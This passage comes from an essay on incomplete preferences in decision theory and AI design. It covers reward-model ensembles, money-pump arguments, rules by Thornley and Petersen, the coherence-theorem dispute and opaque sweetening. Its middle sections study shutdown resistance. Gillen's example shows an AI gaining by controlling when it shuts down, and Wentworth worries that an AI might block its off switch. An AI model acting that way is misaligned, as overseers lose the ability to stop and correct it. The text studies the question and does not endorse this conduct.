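The last column of the table is close to Wang's own proposal. An agent would contain an ensemble of reward models, each a weighted sum with slightly different weights. If every model scores the same option highest, the agent prefers that option. If every model scores the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If the models' rankings conflict, it reports a hard choice. Small improvements to one option don't necessarily end the conflict, so the agent passes the sweetening test. Wang bases the design on Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of permissible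 rankings and offers it as a conceptual sketch, without testing its feasibility.

In effect, the ensemble implements the multi-utility theorem. It also shows that Wang's criticism of Pareto methods applies to the inputs developers usually give them. Comparing options on family and public service separately is the same as accepting every weight from 0 to 1, a far wider range than this person accepts. If a system compares the same options on u1 and u2, Pareto dominance gives the right answer for all three pairs. An optimizer can therefore identify gaps in a person's preferences if someone supplies the right functions.

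Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimization, which looks for a choice that does well across a range of possible weights. The first difference Wang gives is that robust optimization uses a continuous range and the ensemble uses a set of precise weightings. This matters little because, by the uniqueness result, the two ends of a range represent the same preferences as the whole range. The second, more important difference is that robust optimization assumes that one weighting is correct but unknown, while the ensemble assumes that no single weighting is correct. Wang imagines ethics experts who agree, with complete certainty, that several weightings are acceptable, so there is no error to guard against.

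### Whether disagreement between models indicates a gap

Reward models learn from limited data, so they can disagree even when the person's preferences have no gap. Suppose the person has a fixed weight of 0.5 and therefore prefers A to D by 60 to 58. If each model estimates this two-point difference with a standard error of three points, each has about a one in four chance of ranking D first. If their errors are independent, two models will disagree about 38% of the time, and ten will fail to agree unanimously about 95% of the time. Adding models to a unanimity rule therefore makes false gaps more common. Real ties are also almost impossible to detect, because estimated scores are rarely exactly equal.

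The ensemble can also miss a gap that exists. The person in the worked case typically gives family a weight of 0.51 when forced to choose. If developers trained every model on those choices, the models would all learn roughly that weight and, with enough data, would agree that A is better than B. To avoid this, developers would have to collect "can't rank" answers or deliberately give the models different weights.

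Setting the weights deliberately would help separate error from a real gap in the person's preferences. Developers could train several copies of the model for each weighting. Disagreement between copies with the same weighting must come from error, and should usually shrink as the data grow. Disagreement between different weightings that remains as the data grow is better evidence of a gap, but only if the person accepts those weightings.

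Somebody therefore has to decide where the range of weights ends. With weights from 0.45 to 0.55, A+ would beat B on every weighting, so the system would record a preference the person doesn't have and complete part of the ranking without anyone having chosen to. With weights from 0 to 1, the system would lose the person's preference for G over A. Except where options tie on some weighting, adding a weighting to the set can only remove strict preferences or leave them unchanged, and dropping one can only add strict preferences or leave them unchanged.

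The person's answers can help set the range of acceptable weights. If A needs eight extra points on both values to at least match B on every acceptable weighting, the lowest acceptable weight satisfies 80w − 40 + 8 = 0, which gives 0.4. If B needs the same eight points to match A, the highest acceptable weight is 0.6. Two questions are enough here only because there are two values and the scores are known. With five values, the acceptable weightings form a region in four dimensions, and finding its edges would take many more questions.

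People's preferences are also unlikely to have thresholds this exact. The model implies that A and B are unranked when A has 7.9 extra points and that A is preferred when it has 8.1, but no one could reliably report such a threshold. Economists disagree about what should happen at exactly eight points, where A ties with B on u2 and beats it on u1. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's version counts this as a preference for A, but Evren's doesn't, because it requires a strict advantage on every function. Under Evren's version, maximizing any one function in the set always leads to a maximal option, but an improvement with no drawback sometimes doesn't count as a preference.

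Returning to a single function would not avoid false precision, because it would replace two questionable edges with one questionable weight and use that weight to rank everything. A system could instead use two ranges, say 0.42 to 0.58 for weightings the person clearly accepts and 0.38 to 0.62 for those they might accept. It would report a gap between A and B if A had fewer than 6.4 extra points, and a preference for A if it had more than 9.6. In between, it would report the case as unclear. These limits are also somewhat arbitrary, but a small error in one of them would only change a clear answer to an unclear one or the reverse, and would not turn a gap directly into a preference.

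## Whether unranked options lead to sure losses

Someone who has no ranking of A and B has no objection to swapping one for the other, and a series of such swaps can leave them with less than they started with. This is probably the most serious argument that incomplete preferences should be completed, because it assumes only that nobody should knowingly end up with less than they could have kept, not that people ought to have an opinion about every pair of options.

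Suppose the person in the worked case holds A and knows that two offers are coming. First they can swap A for B. If they do, they can then swap B for A-, which scores five points less than A on both family and public service. They have no preference between A and B, or between B and A-, so they may make both swaps. If they do, they end up with A-, although they could have kept A by refusing the first swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson traces this money pump to Ruth Chang, who described it in 1997.

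The person could protect themselves by swapping only for something they strictly prefer. They would then refuse B and keep A. But suppose they start with A- and can swap it for B, and then swap B for A. Although they would like to end up with A, they don't prefer B to A-, so they refuse the first swap and never get the chance to make the second. As before, they hold A- when A was available. This can happen even when nobody is trying to exploit them, whenever the route to an improvement passes through an option they can't rank against what they have.

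### A pump that forces the loss

The person in Chang's pump is not required to make either swap. They might stop at B, and whoever arranged the offers would then have traded B for A, possibly at a loss. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and looks for one in which the rules of rational choice require the losing move.

Gustafsson holds that if a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. It can't be the second swap, because A is no longer available by then and the person has no preference between B and A-, so it must be the first. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person happens to do later, so the first swap was a mistake even if the person would have stopped at B. This gives a rule of precaution, under which it is irrational to give up an option if you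 might later choose a worse version of it and have no preference that would stop you.

The rule defeats Chang's pump, but a longer pump exploits anyone who follows the rule. Let A-- score seven points less than A on both values, and let B- score five points less than B. These reductions are small enough that A-- is still unranked against B, and B- is still unranked against A. The person holds A and faces up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series. They reason backwards from the last offer.

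| Offer | The person can swap A for | Refusing would lead to | What the person concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B- | A | No preference, so either could happen |
| Third | B | A or B- | Accept, because refusing might end in B- |
| Second | A-- | B | No preference, so either could happen |
| First | A- | A-- or B | Accept, because refusing might end in A-- |

The person therefore accepts A- immediately, although they could have kept A by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson notes that adding many earlier rounds of small payments could make the loss ruinous.

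Gustafsson lists ten assumptions behind this argument. One is that if a combination of preferences would force a person into irrationality in even one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation. On that assumption, it doesn't matter that nobody is likely to face these four offers. The assumption may be reasonable in a theory of rationality, but a designer also needs to know how likely the loss is and how easily a system could avoid it.

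The most questionable assumption is that options the person has already passed up have no bearing on what they should choose now. Someone who reaches the fourth offer has just refused B, and could easily refuse B- as well. They don't prefer B- to A, so by their own preferences refusing doesn't leave them worse off. If they know in advance that they will refuse B-, they can turn down B at the third offer without risk, and no longer have to accept it as a precaution.

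### A rule against going backwards

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, replied to the pump in 2023 with a rule of this kind: never choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. In Chang's pump, a person who swaps A for B has turned down A, so they won't then accept A-. They end up with A or B, and neither is worse than any option they had.

Such a rule would be much less attractive if it sometimes required the agent to act against its preferences. Thornley argues that the rule never requires this if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers it will receive, and it can predict its later choices and take them into account.

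The rule never requires an agent to choose against its preferences. Suppose an agent that looks ahead turns down X to reach a later choice between Y and Z. At least one of Y and Z is not worse than X, since otherwise the agent would have taken X. Suppose Y is worse than X, so the rule requires the agent to choose Z. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But it prefers X to Y, so by transitivity it would also prefer X to Z. Both Y and Z would then be worse than X, which we have already ruled out. The same reasoning works for longer lists of options.

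The assumption about foresight is needed. Suppose the person gives up A for B, and then B unexpectedly becomes unavailable, leaving only A- and A--. The rule forbids both. Taking A- is sensible, but it leaves the person with less than they could have kept. However, someone who preferred B to A could have had the same bad luck, so we can't attribute this loss to the gap in the person's preferences.

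Gustafsson denies that rationality requires a similar policy, on which people stick to a plan unless they come to prefer departing from it. Suppose the person planned to keep A and has reached the fourth offer. They rejected the plan ending in B- only because another plan, ending in B, was better. B is no longer available, and Gustafsson thinks its loss is a sunk cost, which gives them no reason to refuse B-.

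This seems a fair objection to the claim that accepting B- would be irrational at that point. But people who make sunk cost mistakes usually choose the worse remaining option, as when someone sits through a bad play because the ticket was expensive. Here neither remaining option is worse, so the person loses nothing by refusing B- and avoids the money pump. A designer also only needs to know that a system will follow the rule, not whether breaking it would be irrational.

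Gustafsson also argues that anyone who has to change their preferences to escape a money pump has conceded that the original ones were irrational. This argument doesn't work against Thornley's rule, because an agent can follow it without filling any gaps in its preferences.

The rule still allows one loss. In the four-offer pump it excludes A-- and B-, so refusing the first offer leads to either A or B. If the person expects to keep A, they will refuse A-, which is worse. But if they expect to end up with B, they have no preference between B and A-. They haven't turned anything down yet, so the rule lets them accept A- while A is still available. The mirror case has the same structure. To avoid both losses, the person has to consider the options each path leads to as well as the ones they have already turned down.

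### Comparing whole plans

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that does this, called dynamic strong maximality. At each choice the agent considers all the plans it can still carry out and discards any whose result is worse than another's. Among the rest, it also discards any plan that was worse than another when both were available earlier. It may follow any plan that remains. (Petersen's version has a further step for ties, which makes no difference if preferences are transitive.)

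In the mirror case the person has three plans: keep A-, swap it for B and stop, or swap it for B and then swap B for A. The third is better than the first because it ends with A rather than A-, so the person won't keep A-. In the four-offer pump the possible results are A, A-, A--, B and B-. A is better than A- and A--, and B is better than B-, so only plans ending in A or B are acceptable. If the person aims for A and reaches the fourth offer, they refuse B- because they could have had B.

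Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never carries out a plan that is worse than another it could have followed. The result covers pumps that force a loss, pumps that merely permit one, and missed gains like the one in the mirror case. The agent's preferences need only be Suzumura consistent, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

The main step is to show that a plan that is acceptable at the start stays acceptable while the agent carries it out, and that any plan the agent would accept later was acceptable at the start. This also holds when chance events occur along the way, as long as their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen removes that condition with a version in which the agent reasons backwards from its last choice.

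These results assume that the agent knows which choices might come up. Petersen also considers agents that discover new choices. Suppose the person gives up A+ for B, expecting no further choices, and then finds that they can swap B for A. They have no ranking of A and B, but A is worse than the A+ they gave up, so an extended version of the rule requires them to keep B. Petersen calls this narrowing of acceptable options trammelling, and the worry is that enough of it would leave the agent acting as if it had a complete ranking.

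Petersen shows that trammelling doesn't occur if the new choices involve only outcomes that the agent had already considered. Even with new outcomes, it can't close every gap if the options fall into classes and the agent ranks all the options within each class but none across classes. At least one option from each class then remains open to the agent.

But the worked case doesn't meet that last condition, because the person can compare A with a version of A that has nine extra points, and that version with B, but can't compare A with B. So the guarantee covers only gaps that no improvement would close, which are less familiar than gaps like this one, which a large enough improvement closes.

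### The dispute over coherence theorems

Money pumps matter in AI safety partly because of a common argument that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. Its proponents claim that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. They also claim that advanced AI systems would not follow such strategies. Many writers add that a system that maximizes expected utility would probably seek power and resist being switched off.

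Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness and isn't about losses. Savage's theorem derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities, but it also starts from axioms about preference. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

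Critics replied that this was unfair, because any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves out some of its conditions. One offered a small coherence theorem as a counterexample. It concerns an agent that can state how much it would pay to switch from any possible world to any other. If no series of switches that returns the agent to its starting world would cost it money overall, its preferences can't be circular. But an agent that can put a price on every switch already has complete preferences. The two sides largely agreed about this, but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or had only been brief.

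The case for completeness therefore has to come from arguments like Gustafsson's, which rest on contestable assumptions. This matters because the arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments* for the other axioms of expected utility theory rely on completeness. Gustafsson's earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational people may have gaps in their preferences. It works if their preferences are merely indeterminate, meaning that they have a complete ranking but there is no definite answer about what it is.

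### Gains from a deal between utilities

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, argued in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences follow dominated strategies. Their argument treats such an agent as a committee, with one member for each utility function, that makes a change only if no member objects. The members can all do better by making a deal in advance, which makes the agent's preferences more complete.

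In the worked case, suppose a fair coin will decide what the person holds and what they can swap it for.

| Coin | The person holds | They can swap it for | Change in u1 | Change in u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | B+ | −3 | +13 |
| Tails | B | A+ | +13 | −3 |

Each swap is between unranked options, so a committee that requires agreement will refuse both and have an expected score of 60 on each utility. If the members agree before the toss to accept whichever swap comes up, the expected score is 65 on each. Each member risks a small loss in one case for a larger gain in the other. After making this agreement, the agent behaves as if it preferred B+ to A and A+ to B.

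If the chance of heads is p, accepting both swaps changes the expected value of u1 by 13 − 16p and of u2 by 16p − 3, so both rise only if p is between 3/16 and 13/16. If heads has a 90% chance, u1 would lose 1.4 points on average, and the first member would refuse the deal. The committee could instead agree to accept A+ whenever the coin lands tails, but B+ only 30% of the time when it lands heads. Then u1 gains about 0.5 points on average and u2 about 3.2. The members can find some deal of this kind whenever both results are possible.

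Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, used similar reasoning against Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist shutdown. The proposed AI has no preference between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times, so it has no reason to interfere with the off switch. In Gillen's example, an AI has a 90% chance of ending up in good circumstances and a 10% chance of ending up in bad ones. It would rather continue in good circumstances than in bad ones, but can't rank shutdown against either.

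If this AI shuts itself down half the time regardless of circumstances, it has a 45% chance of continuing in good circumstances and a 5% chance of continuing in bad ones. It could instead always shut down when circumstances are bad and shut down 44.4% of the time when they are good. Its overall chance of shutting down would still be 50%, but it would now have a 50% chance of continuing in good circumstances and no chance of continuing in bad ones. The AI prefers this plan, so it has a reason to control when it shuts down.

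Thornley doesn't think opportunities like these give an agent a reason to change its preferences. An agent that knows about the deal can already choose the better plan because it prefers the better gamble, and one that doesn't know about the deal won't change its preferences to take advantage of it. A far-sighted designer building a short-sighted agent, however, might have a reason to give it fewer gaps in its preferences. We could infer little from that case about agents that can look ahead for themselves.

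This reply works for the coin example. Before the toss, the person prefers the plan of accepting both swaps because it scores higher on both utilities. If the coin lands heads, they can swap A for B+ without acting against any preference, while still leaving the two unranked. The committee loses out because it refuses every swap between unranked options, as in the mirror case, but having a gap in one's preferences doesn't require that policy.

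In an exchange with Wentworth, Petersen makes the related point that an agent following dynamic strong maximality has already excluded every plan that is worse than another, so it has nothing more to gain from a deal. Petersen also objects to treating the agent as a committee, since a single agent with incomplete preferences need not behave like a group of agents with complete ones.

Wentworth replied that Petersen's rule only moves the problem to the start. The agent picks one acceptable plan and from then on acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Wentworth worried that an AI with an off switch might settle on a plan in which the switch is never pressed, and then stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen answered that other parts of Thornley's proposal are meant to prevent this.

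### Does following a plan amount to completion?

Gillen later made the charge more directly. As far as Gillen could see, an agent that chooses a plan by Petersen's rule and sticks to it acts exactly like an agent with completed preferences. If designers would be happy with any of several complete rankings, they could pick one arbitrarily and build it in. On this view, Petersen's rule only lets the AI make the same arbitrary pick just before it starts acting.

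Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But we can't conclude that it prefers hay, because it could just as well have set off towards the water.

Petersen replies to Gillen that only the incomplete preferences predict what the person will do in general. Suppose the person chooses from A, A+ and B. They will take A+ or B, which we could explain by saying that A+ and B are tied. Then suppose the options are A+, B and B+. If A+ and B were tied, B+ would be better than A+, so the person would have to take B+. But they may still take A+. The tie therefore explains only the first choice, while incomplete preferences explain both.

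Gillen accepts that gaps in an agent's preferences are useful for predicting what it will do. But any particular course of action could also have come from some complete ranking, so Gillen sees no reason for a designer to prefer an agent with gaps.

This is nearly right for a single run of choices. If an agent can randomize among a limited number of plans and picks one that no mixture of the others beats on both u1 and u2, that plan maximizes some weighted average of the two utilities. An agent that can't randomize has slightly more freedom, since it may still choose the balanced option D over A and B. So the better an agent is at planning and randomizing, the more complete its preferences will look in any one run.

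But a system that acts for people makes many runs of choices. If its designers fix the weight on family at 0.55, it will choose A for everyone who has this gap. A system that keeps the gap treats plans ending in A and plans ending in B as acceptable, so it can ask the person which to follow before it starts. The system with the fixed weight has no reason to ask, because it ranks A above B.

### Which completion would prevent the loss

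Even if Gustafsson is right that a person must fill the gaps in their preferences to be safe from money pumps, this would not tell us how to fill them. A weight on family of either 0.55 or 0.45 would protect the person from every pump described here, but the two weights rank A and B in opposite orders. A weight of 0.9 would also protect them, although it would overturn preferences they actually have, such as preferring B to a version of A that scores nine points less on both values. Any ranking that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory offers the same protection, however little it reflects the person's values.

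A deal does exclude some weights, which may make the contracting argument seem stronger. Swapping A for B+ is an improvement only if family's weight is below 0.5625, and swapping B for A+ is an improvement only if it is above 0.4375. Someone who agrees to both swaps is therefore acting as if the weight were between those two figures. That range is narrower than 0.4 to 0.6, but it still includes 0.45 and 0.55, so it doesn't settle which of A and B is better.

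With different odds, the deal would settle how A and B rank, but for a bad reason, since the ranking would depend on the coin's bias. When heads has a 90% chance, the best deals that benefit both utilities involve always accepting A+ and only sometimes accepting B+. Accepting B+ only sometimes makes sense if B+ and A are exactly tied, which requires a weight of 0.5625, and that weight ranks A above B. When tails has a 90% chance, the same reasoning gives a weight of 0.4375 and ranks B above A, even though the person cares about family and public service to the same degree in both cases.

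## How to choose between gambles when their outcomes are unranked

The reply to the argument for deals between utilities relied on the assumption that, before a coin toss, the person prefers whichever plan has the higher expected score on both u1 and u2, even if they can't rank what the plans would give them once the coin has landed. Several philosophers reject this assumption. The puzzle they disagree about, known as opaque sweetening, comes from Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010).

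Suppose the person in the worked case must choose between two gambles on a fair coin.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected u1 | Expected u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened | A+ | B+ | 65 | 65 |
| Plain | B | A | 60 | 60 |

If the coin lands heads, the sweetened gamble yields A+ and the plain one yields B. If it lands tails, the sweetened gamble yields B+ and the plain one yields A. The person can't rank either pair, so they know in advance that they won't prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome to the plain one's. Yet the plain gamble offers even chances of A and B, and the sweetened gamble offers the same chances of better versions of both.

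### Two principles in conflict

Under stochastic dominance, a person should prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better results. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) defines it by comparing how likely two gambles are to yield something at least as good as each possible result.

| Result at least as good as | Sweetened | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
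| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A+ | 1/2 | 0 |
| B+ | 1/2 | 0 |

The sweetened gamble is never less likely to reach a given standard and is sometimes more likely, so the person should prefer it.

This definition is standard, but Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, accepts an argument by Russell that it goes wrong when preferences have gaps. Suppose that, in the worked case, a risky gamble gives a half chance of an option scoring 65 on both values and a half chance of one scoring zero on both. The option scoring 65 is better than both A and B, so the gamble has a half chance of matching or beating A, and the same for B. A fair toss between A and B does no better by this measure, and it has no chance of an outcome as good as the option scoring 65. The definition therefore ranks the risky gamble above the toss, even though the gamble ends in disaster half the time.

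Lederman gives a version that avoids this. One gamble is better than another if both can be divided into slices of equal probability and paired so that each slice of the first is at least as good as its partner, and at least one is strictly better. The risky gamble fails this test because its zero outcome has no suitable partner. In Hare's puzzle, A+ pairs with A and B+ with B, so the sweetened gamble is still better.

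The opposing principle, statewise maximality, compares the gambles in each state of the world, here heads and tails. If the person doesn't prefer one gamble's outcome to the other's in any state, they aren't required to prefer that gamble. They may therefore take the plain gamble.

### Why either gamble might be permissible

Hare saw good arguments on both sides. According to Bales and colleagues, one argument for permitting either gamble is that a fully informed version of you would know how the coin had landed and would have no preference between the results. It seems reasonable to defer to someone who shares your values and knows more than you do.

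Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, appeals to the purpose of decision theory. A donor is carrying cash for either a free meals programme or a school arts programme, which are on a par. One charity's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. Driving east would also let the donor give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase. Every way of weighing the charities gives driving east a higher expected value, but the donor knows that its outcome won't be better than that of driving west, because a lift is too small a benefit to make either donation better than the other.

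Schoenfield concludes that the donor may drive either way, arguing that expected value matters only as a guide to getting what is valuable. Schoenfield therefore describes as an "expected-value fetish" any requirement to choose the option with higher expected value even when its outcome is certain to be no better. Schoenfield thinks that treating the comparison as vague may not help, because it would then be definitely true that the donor ought to drive east, although neither outcome is definitely better.

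Bales and colleagues weaken ordinary dominance reasoning to reach a similar principle, which they call Competitiveness. They argue that choosing an option is permissible if it is no worse than the alternatives in any state. They contrast the puzzle with a simpler case, in which a single closed box contains either A or B and the person can take it with or without an extra dollar. The person must take the dollar, because doing so is better whatever the box contains. In the puzzle, the sweetened gamble is not better in any state.

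### Why the sweetened gamble might be required

Hare leaned towards the view that the person must take the sweetened gamble. The improvement is a reason to take it, and the person knows of no reason to take the plain gamble instead. The single-box case also offers the same chances of the same results, so if only those chances matter, the person should take the improvement in both cases. Hare's theory, prospectism, permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under some completion of the person's preferences. In the worked case, the sweetened gamble has an expected utility of 65 and the plain one 60, whatever weight family is given.

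Critics doubt that reasons can be counted in this way. Schoenfield notes that the donor's reason for driving west might be to help whichever charity is there, which is no reason to drive east. Bales and colleagues describe someone who has lost everything in a fire and must choose between two boxes. A coin toss decided which box got a voucher for a suit shop and which got a voucher for a casual clothes shop. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin landed heads, each box contains a suit.

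| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Suit-shop voucher, suit, dollar | Casual voucher, dollar |
| Left | Casual voucher, suit | Suit-shop voucher |

Both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right box has the dollar. But the person should take the left box, because owning a suit and having money for casual clothes is far better than any other result.

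This is a good objection to counting the parts of a result separately when their value depends on how they combine. It is weaker in the worked case, where the scores for family and public service are just added together. It does not affect stochastic dominance, which compares whole results and does not favour the right box.

Bales and colleagues also replace the coin with a die. With one box, the person should take the extra dollar whatever the odds. But if the sweetened gamble yields A+ on a six and B+ otherwise, while the plain gamble yields B on a six and A otherwise, prospectism permits either. They find this surprising because it doesn't match the intuition behind prospectism. The worked case suggests that this happens because the sweetened gamble now usually leads to the public service career and the plain one to the family career, so the choice is partly between A and B again. The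 sweetened gamble scores a third of a point lower on u1. With slightly less uneven odds, it would score higher on both utilities, so prospectism doesn't need perfectly even odds to favor it here, although stochastic dominance does.

### Swapping heads and tails

Suppose we swap the results of the plain gamble, so that it yields A on heads and B on tails. The sweetened gamble now does better however the coin lands. If the swap doesn't change how good the plain gamble is, the person should also prefer the sweetened gamble to the original plain one.

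Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents this as an impossibility result. Someone with gaps in their preferences can't consistently accept all four of these claims: such swaps are neutral; a gamble is better than another if it does better in every state; anything better than one of two equally good gambles is better than the other; and statewise maximality is true.

Rabinowicz sides with Hare in this dispute. Doody reports that Rabinowicz defends Permutation, a principle very similar to the idea that only the chances of each outcome matter. Ralf Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also argues for using stochastic dominance when some outcomes are not comparable.

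A defender of statewise maximality can reply that the two versions of the plain gamble are unranked, not equally good, because the person knows that one will yield A and the other B, and has no ranking of A and B. So assuming that swaps are neutral won't persuade such a defender.

### Francis and Gustafsson's argument

Francis and Gustafsson first respond to the argument about deferring to an informed self. Suppose one gamble yields A+ on heads and A on tails, and another yields A on heads and A+ on tails. Before the toss, a person should be indifferent between the gambles, even though they know they won't be indifferent between the results once they learn how the coin landed. So not every known feature of informed preferences carries over to preferences before the toss, and defenders of the argument need to explain why a lack of preference does. Francis and Gustafsson note that Rabinowicz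 makes the same point.

Schoenfield claims that only final outcomes matter. One way to apply this claim is to count the states in which the person prefers one gamble's result to the other's, and treat all other states as neutral. This leads to a cycle if the three states below are equally likely.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | A+ | B | A |
| Q | A | A+ | B |
| R | B | A | A+ |

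P has a better result than Q in state 1, and the person doesn't rank the two gambles' results in the other states, so P comes out better overall. For the same reason, Q beats R and R beats P. This cycle doesn't refute Schoenfield's principle, which only makes choices permissible. But it is a problem for a stronger form of Competitiveness that Bales and colleagues find plausible, which requires a person to choose an option that is never worse over one that sometimes is.

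Francis and Gustafsson think that caring about outcomes means caring about what makes them good. In the worked case, the sweetened gamble has an expected score of 65 on both family and public service, while the plain gamble has 60 on each. Someone who cares about both values has a reason to prefer the sweetened gamble, even though they prefer neither gamble's outcome overall, whichever way the coin lands.

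Their main argument is meant to show, rather than assume, that swapping A and B between equally likely states is neutral. It uses transitivity and the sure-thing principle, under which a person comparing two gambles can ignore any state where they yield the same result. It also uses an option C that is worse than A and B in every respect. In the worked case, C could score 30 on both values. There are again three equally likely states.

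| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 4 | B | A | C |

1. Gambles 1 and 2 differ only in which state yields A and which yields C. A is better than C in every respect, so there is no trade-off between values, and the person should be indifferent to the swap.
2. Gambles 2 and 3 differ only by a swap of B and C, so the person should be indifferent between them for the same reason.
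3. Gambles 3 and 4 differ only by another swap of A and C.
4. By transitivity, the person should be indifferent between gambles 1 and 4.
5. Those two gambles both yield C in state 3, so the person can ignore that state. What remains is an even chance of A or B, compared with the same gamble after a swap.

The person should therefore be indifferent between the two versions of the plain gamble. Since the sweetened gamble has a better outcome than one version in both states, they should prefer it to the other version as well.

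This is a strong argument because every swap replaces C with something clearly better. It would be strange to accept that a fair coin's two sides are interchangeable in every such case but deny it only for A and B. Francis and Gustafsson admit that their assumption about these swaps resembles stochastic dominance, but it applies only where no trade-off arises. An opponent can still reject the sure-thing principle or transitivity. Doody, who gives a similar argument, thinks defenders of statewise principles should reject transitivity, which may expose them to money pumps.

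Lederman has another objection to statewise maximality. Mira likes marbles and matchsticks and is neutral about risk in each. In one game, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, so the game is worth nothing to her on average. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails, so the game is worth one marble on average. She should prefer the marble game. But she doesn't prefer its result to that of the matchstick game in either state, so statewise maximality permits her to choose the matchstick game.

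### Preferring a gamble to something better than neither prize

Comparing expected scores on u1 and u2 also ranks some gambles that stochastic dominance leaves unranked. For example, it ranks a fair toss between A and B above D, although the person prefers neither A nor B to D. In Hare's puzzle, by contrast, the person does prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, although the two outcomes in each pair occur in different states.

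Lederman thinks a preference for the toss needs explaining. If Mira cares about gambles only for their prizes, it is odd for her to prefer a gamble when she prefers none of its prizes to what she already has. But the preference follows from independence if she is neutral about risk in each good. Lederman shows that one can avoid this result by giving up independence while keeping stochastic dominance, and isn't sure whether that is better than keeping independence. Someone could therefore accept that choosing the sweetened gamble is required and still deny that the toss is better than D.

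Francis and Gustafsson don't find it mysterious that someone could prefer a sure option to a gamble without being able to rank it against either of the gamble's outcomes. In their example, the sure option is a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, and the gamble is an even chance of a job with $100,000 and 55 days or one with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so the sure option is better than its average on both salary and holiday.

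Doody has a harder case for anyone who compares expected scores. In a version adapted to the worked case, a safe gamble adds 4.5 points to both scores, whether the person gets A on heads or B on tails. A mixed gamble gives a five in six chance of the sweetened gamble and a one in six chance of the plain one. Five times out of six, the mixed gamble yields half a point more than the safe one, and otherwise the person can't rank the two results. But the safe gamble has the higher expected score on both utilities, 64.5 against about 64.2. Comparing expected scores therefore requires the person to choose the safe gamble, even though it is not better in any state and is usually worse.

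Doody thinks defenders of this verdict should explain it. They probably can, since the mixed gamble's rare bad result loses 4.5 points of improvement, which outweighs five gains of half a point each. But this explanation relies on comparing what the person gets in one state with what they could have got in another, and opponents of the verdict reject such comparisons.

### Choosing a gamble for someone else

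Suppose an AI system must choose for the person between the sweetened and plain gambles before the coin lands. If stochastic dominance is correct, it has to choose the sweetened one. It can't justify this by naming a result the person will prefer, because they don't rank A+ against B, or B+ against A. If it chose the plain gamble, they could object to the choice, but they wouldn't prefer the result they missed to the one they got.

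Choosing the sweetened gamble doesn't seem to complete the person's preferences. To complete them, the system would have to rank A and B, and the person's acceptable weightings disagree about that ranking, whereas they all favour the sweetened gamble. The system can choose that gamble using only the person's preferences for A+ over A and B+ over B, together with principles about chance. It still has no ranking of A and B, and if it learned that the coin had landed heads, it would have no ranking of A+ and B either.

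But the person may not accept those principles. If they say they can't rank the gambles, the system could show them the argument from swapping heads and tails. They might realize that they prefer the sweetened gamble, or reject one of the argument's steps. If they understood the argument and still had no preference, a system that ranked the gambles anyway would be filling a gap in their preferences, even if it were right about what rationality requires.

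The system should be more cautious about preferring the toss to D. That ranking relies on independence and on accurate scores, and an error of three points in D's scores would reverse it. The argument for the sweetened gamble does not require measuring how much better A+ is than A.

These puzzles don't arise for complete preferences, which a defender of completion might take as a reason to fill the gaps. Lederman thinks they are some evidence for completeness, but not strong evidence. If neither of two outcomes is better for Mira and nothing else is at stake, it is hard to see why she should have to prefer one. Fixing the weight on family would rank A and B, but Mira doesn't need that ranking to choose between the sweetened and plain gambles, because the answer is the same at every weight.

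A system that keeps the gap in its ranking has to be careful about when it chooses. If it waits for the coin to land and then takes any maximal option, it might take B after heads and A after tails, which amounts to choosing the plain gamble. If it did this for thousands of people, each with their own coin, about half would get each career, just as they would with the sweetened gamble, but everyone's career would score five points lower on both family and public service. Comparing whole plans before the toss would rule this out.

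## Ways of completing a ranking and what each one adds

A designer can always fill the gaps in a person's ranking. In 1930 the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order (a transitive ranking that may have gaps but no ties) extends to a complete order, and Bengt Hansson later proved a version that allows ties. For any unranked pair, some completions rank one option higher and others rank the other higher, so the person's preferences don't determine which completion to use.

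The proof fills one gap at a time. In the worked case with six options, suppose we put D above A. B+ is already above D, and A- is already below A, so transitivity requires us to put B+ above A and D above A-. The person had none of these three preferences. Adding a comparison and its consequences this way never produces a contradiction, so we can repeat the step until no gaps are left. For infinitely many options, the proof needs a form of the axiom of choice, and it then shows that a completion exists without giving a way to construct one.

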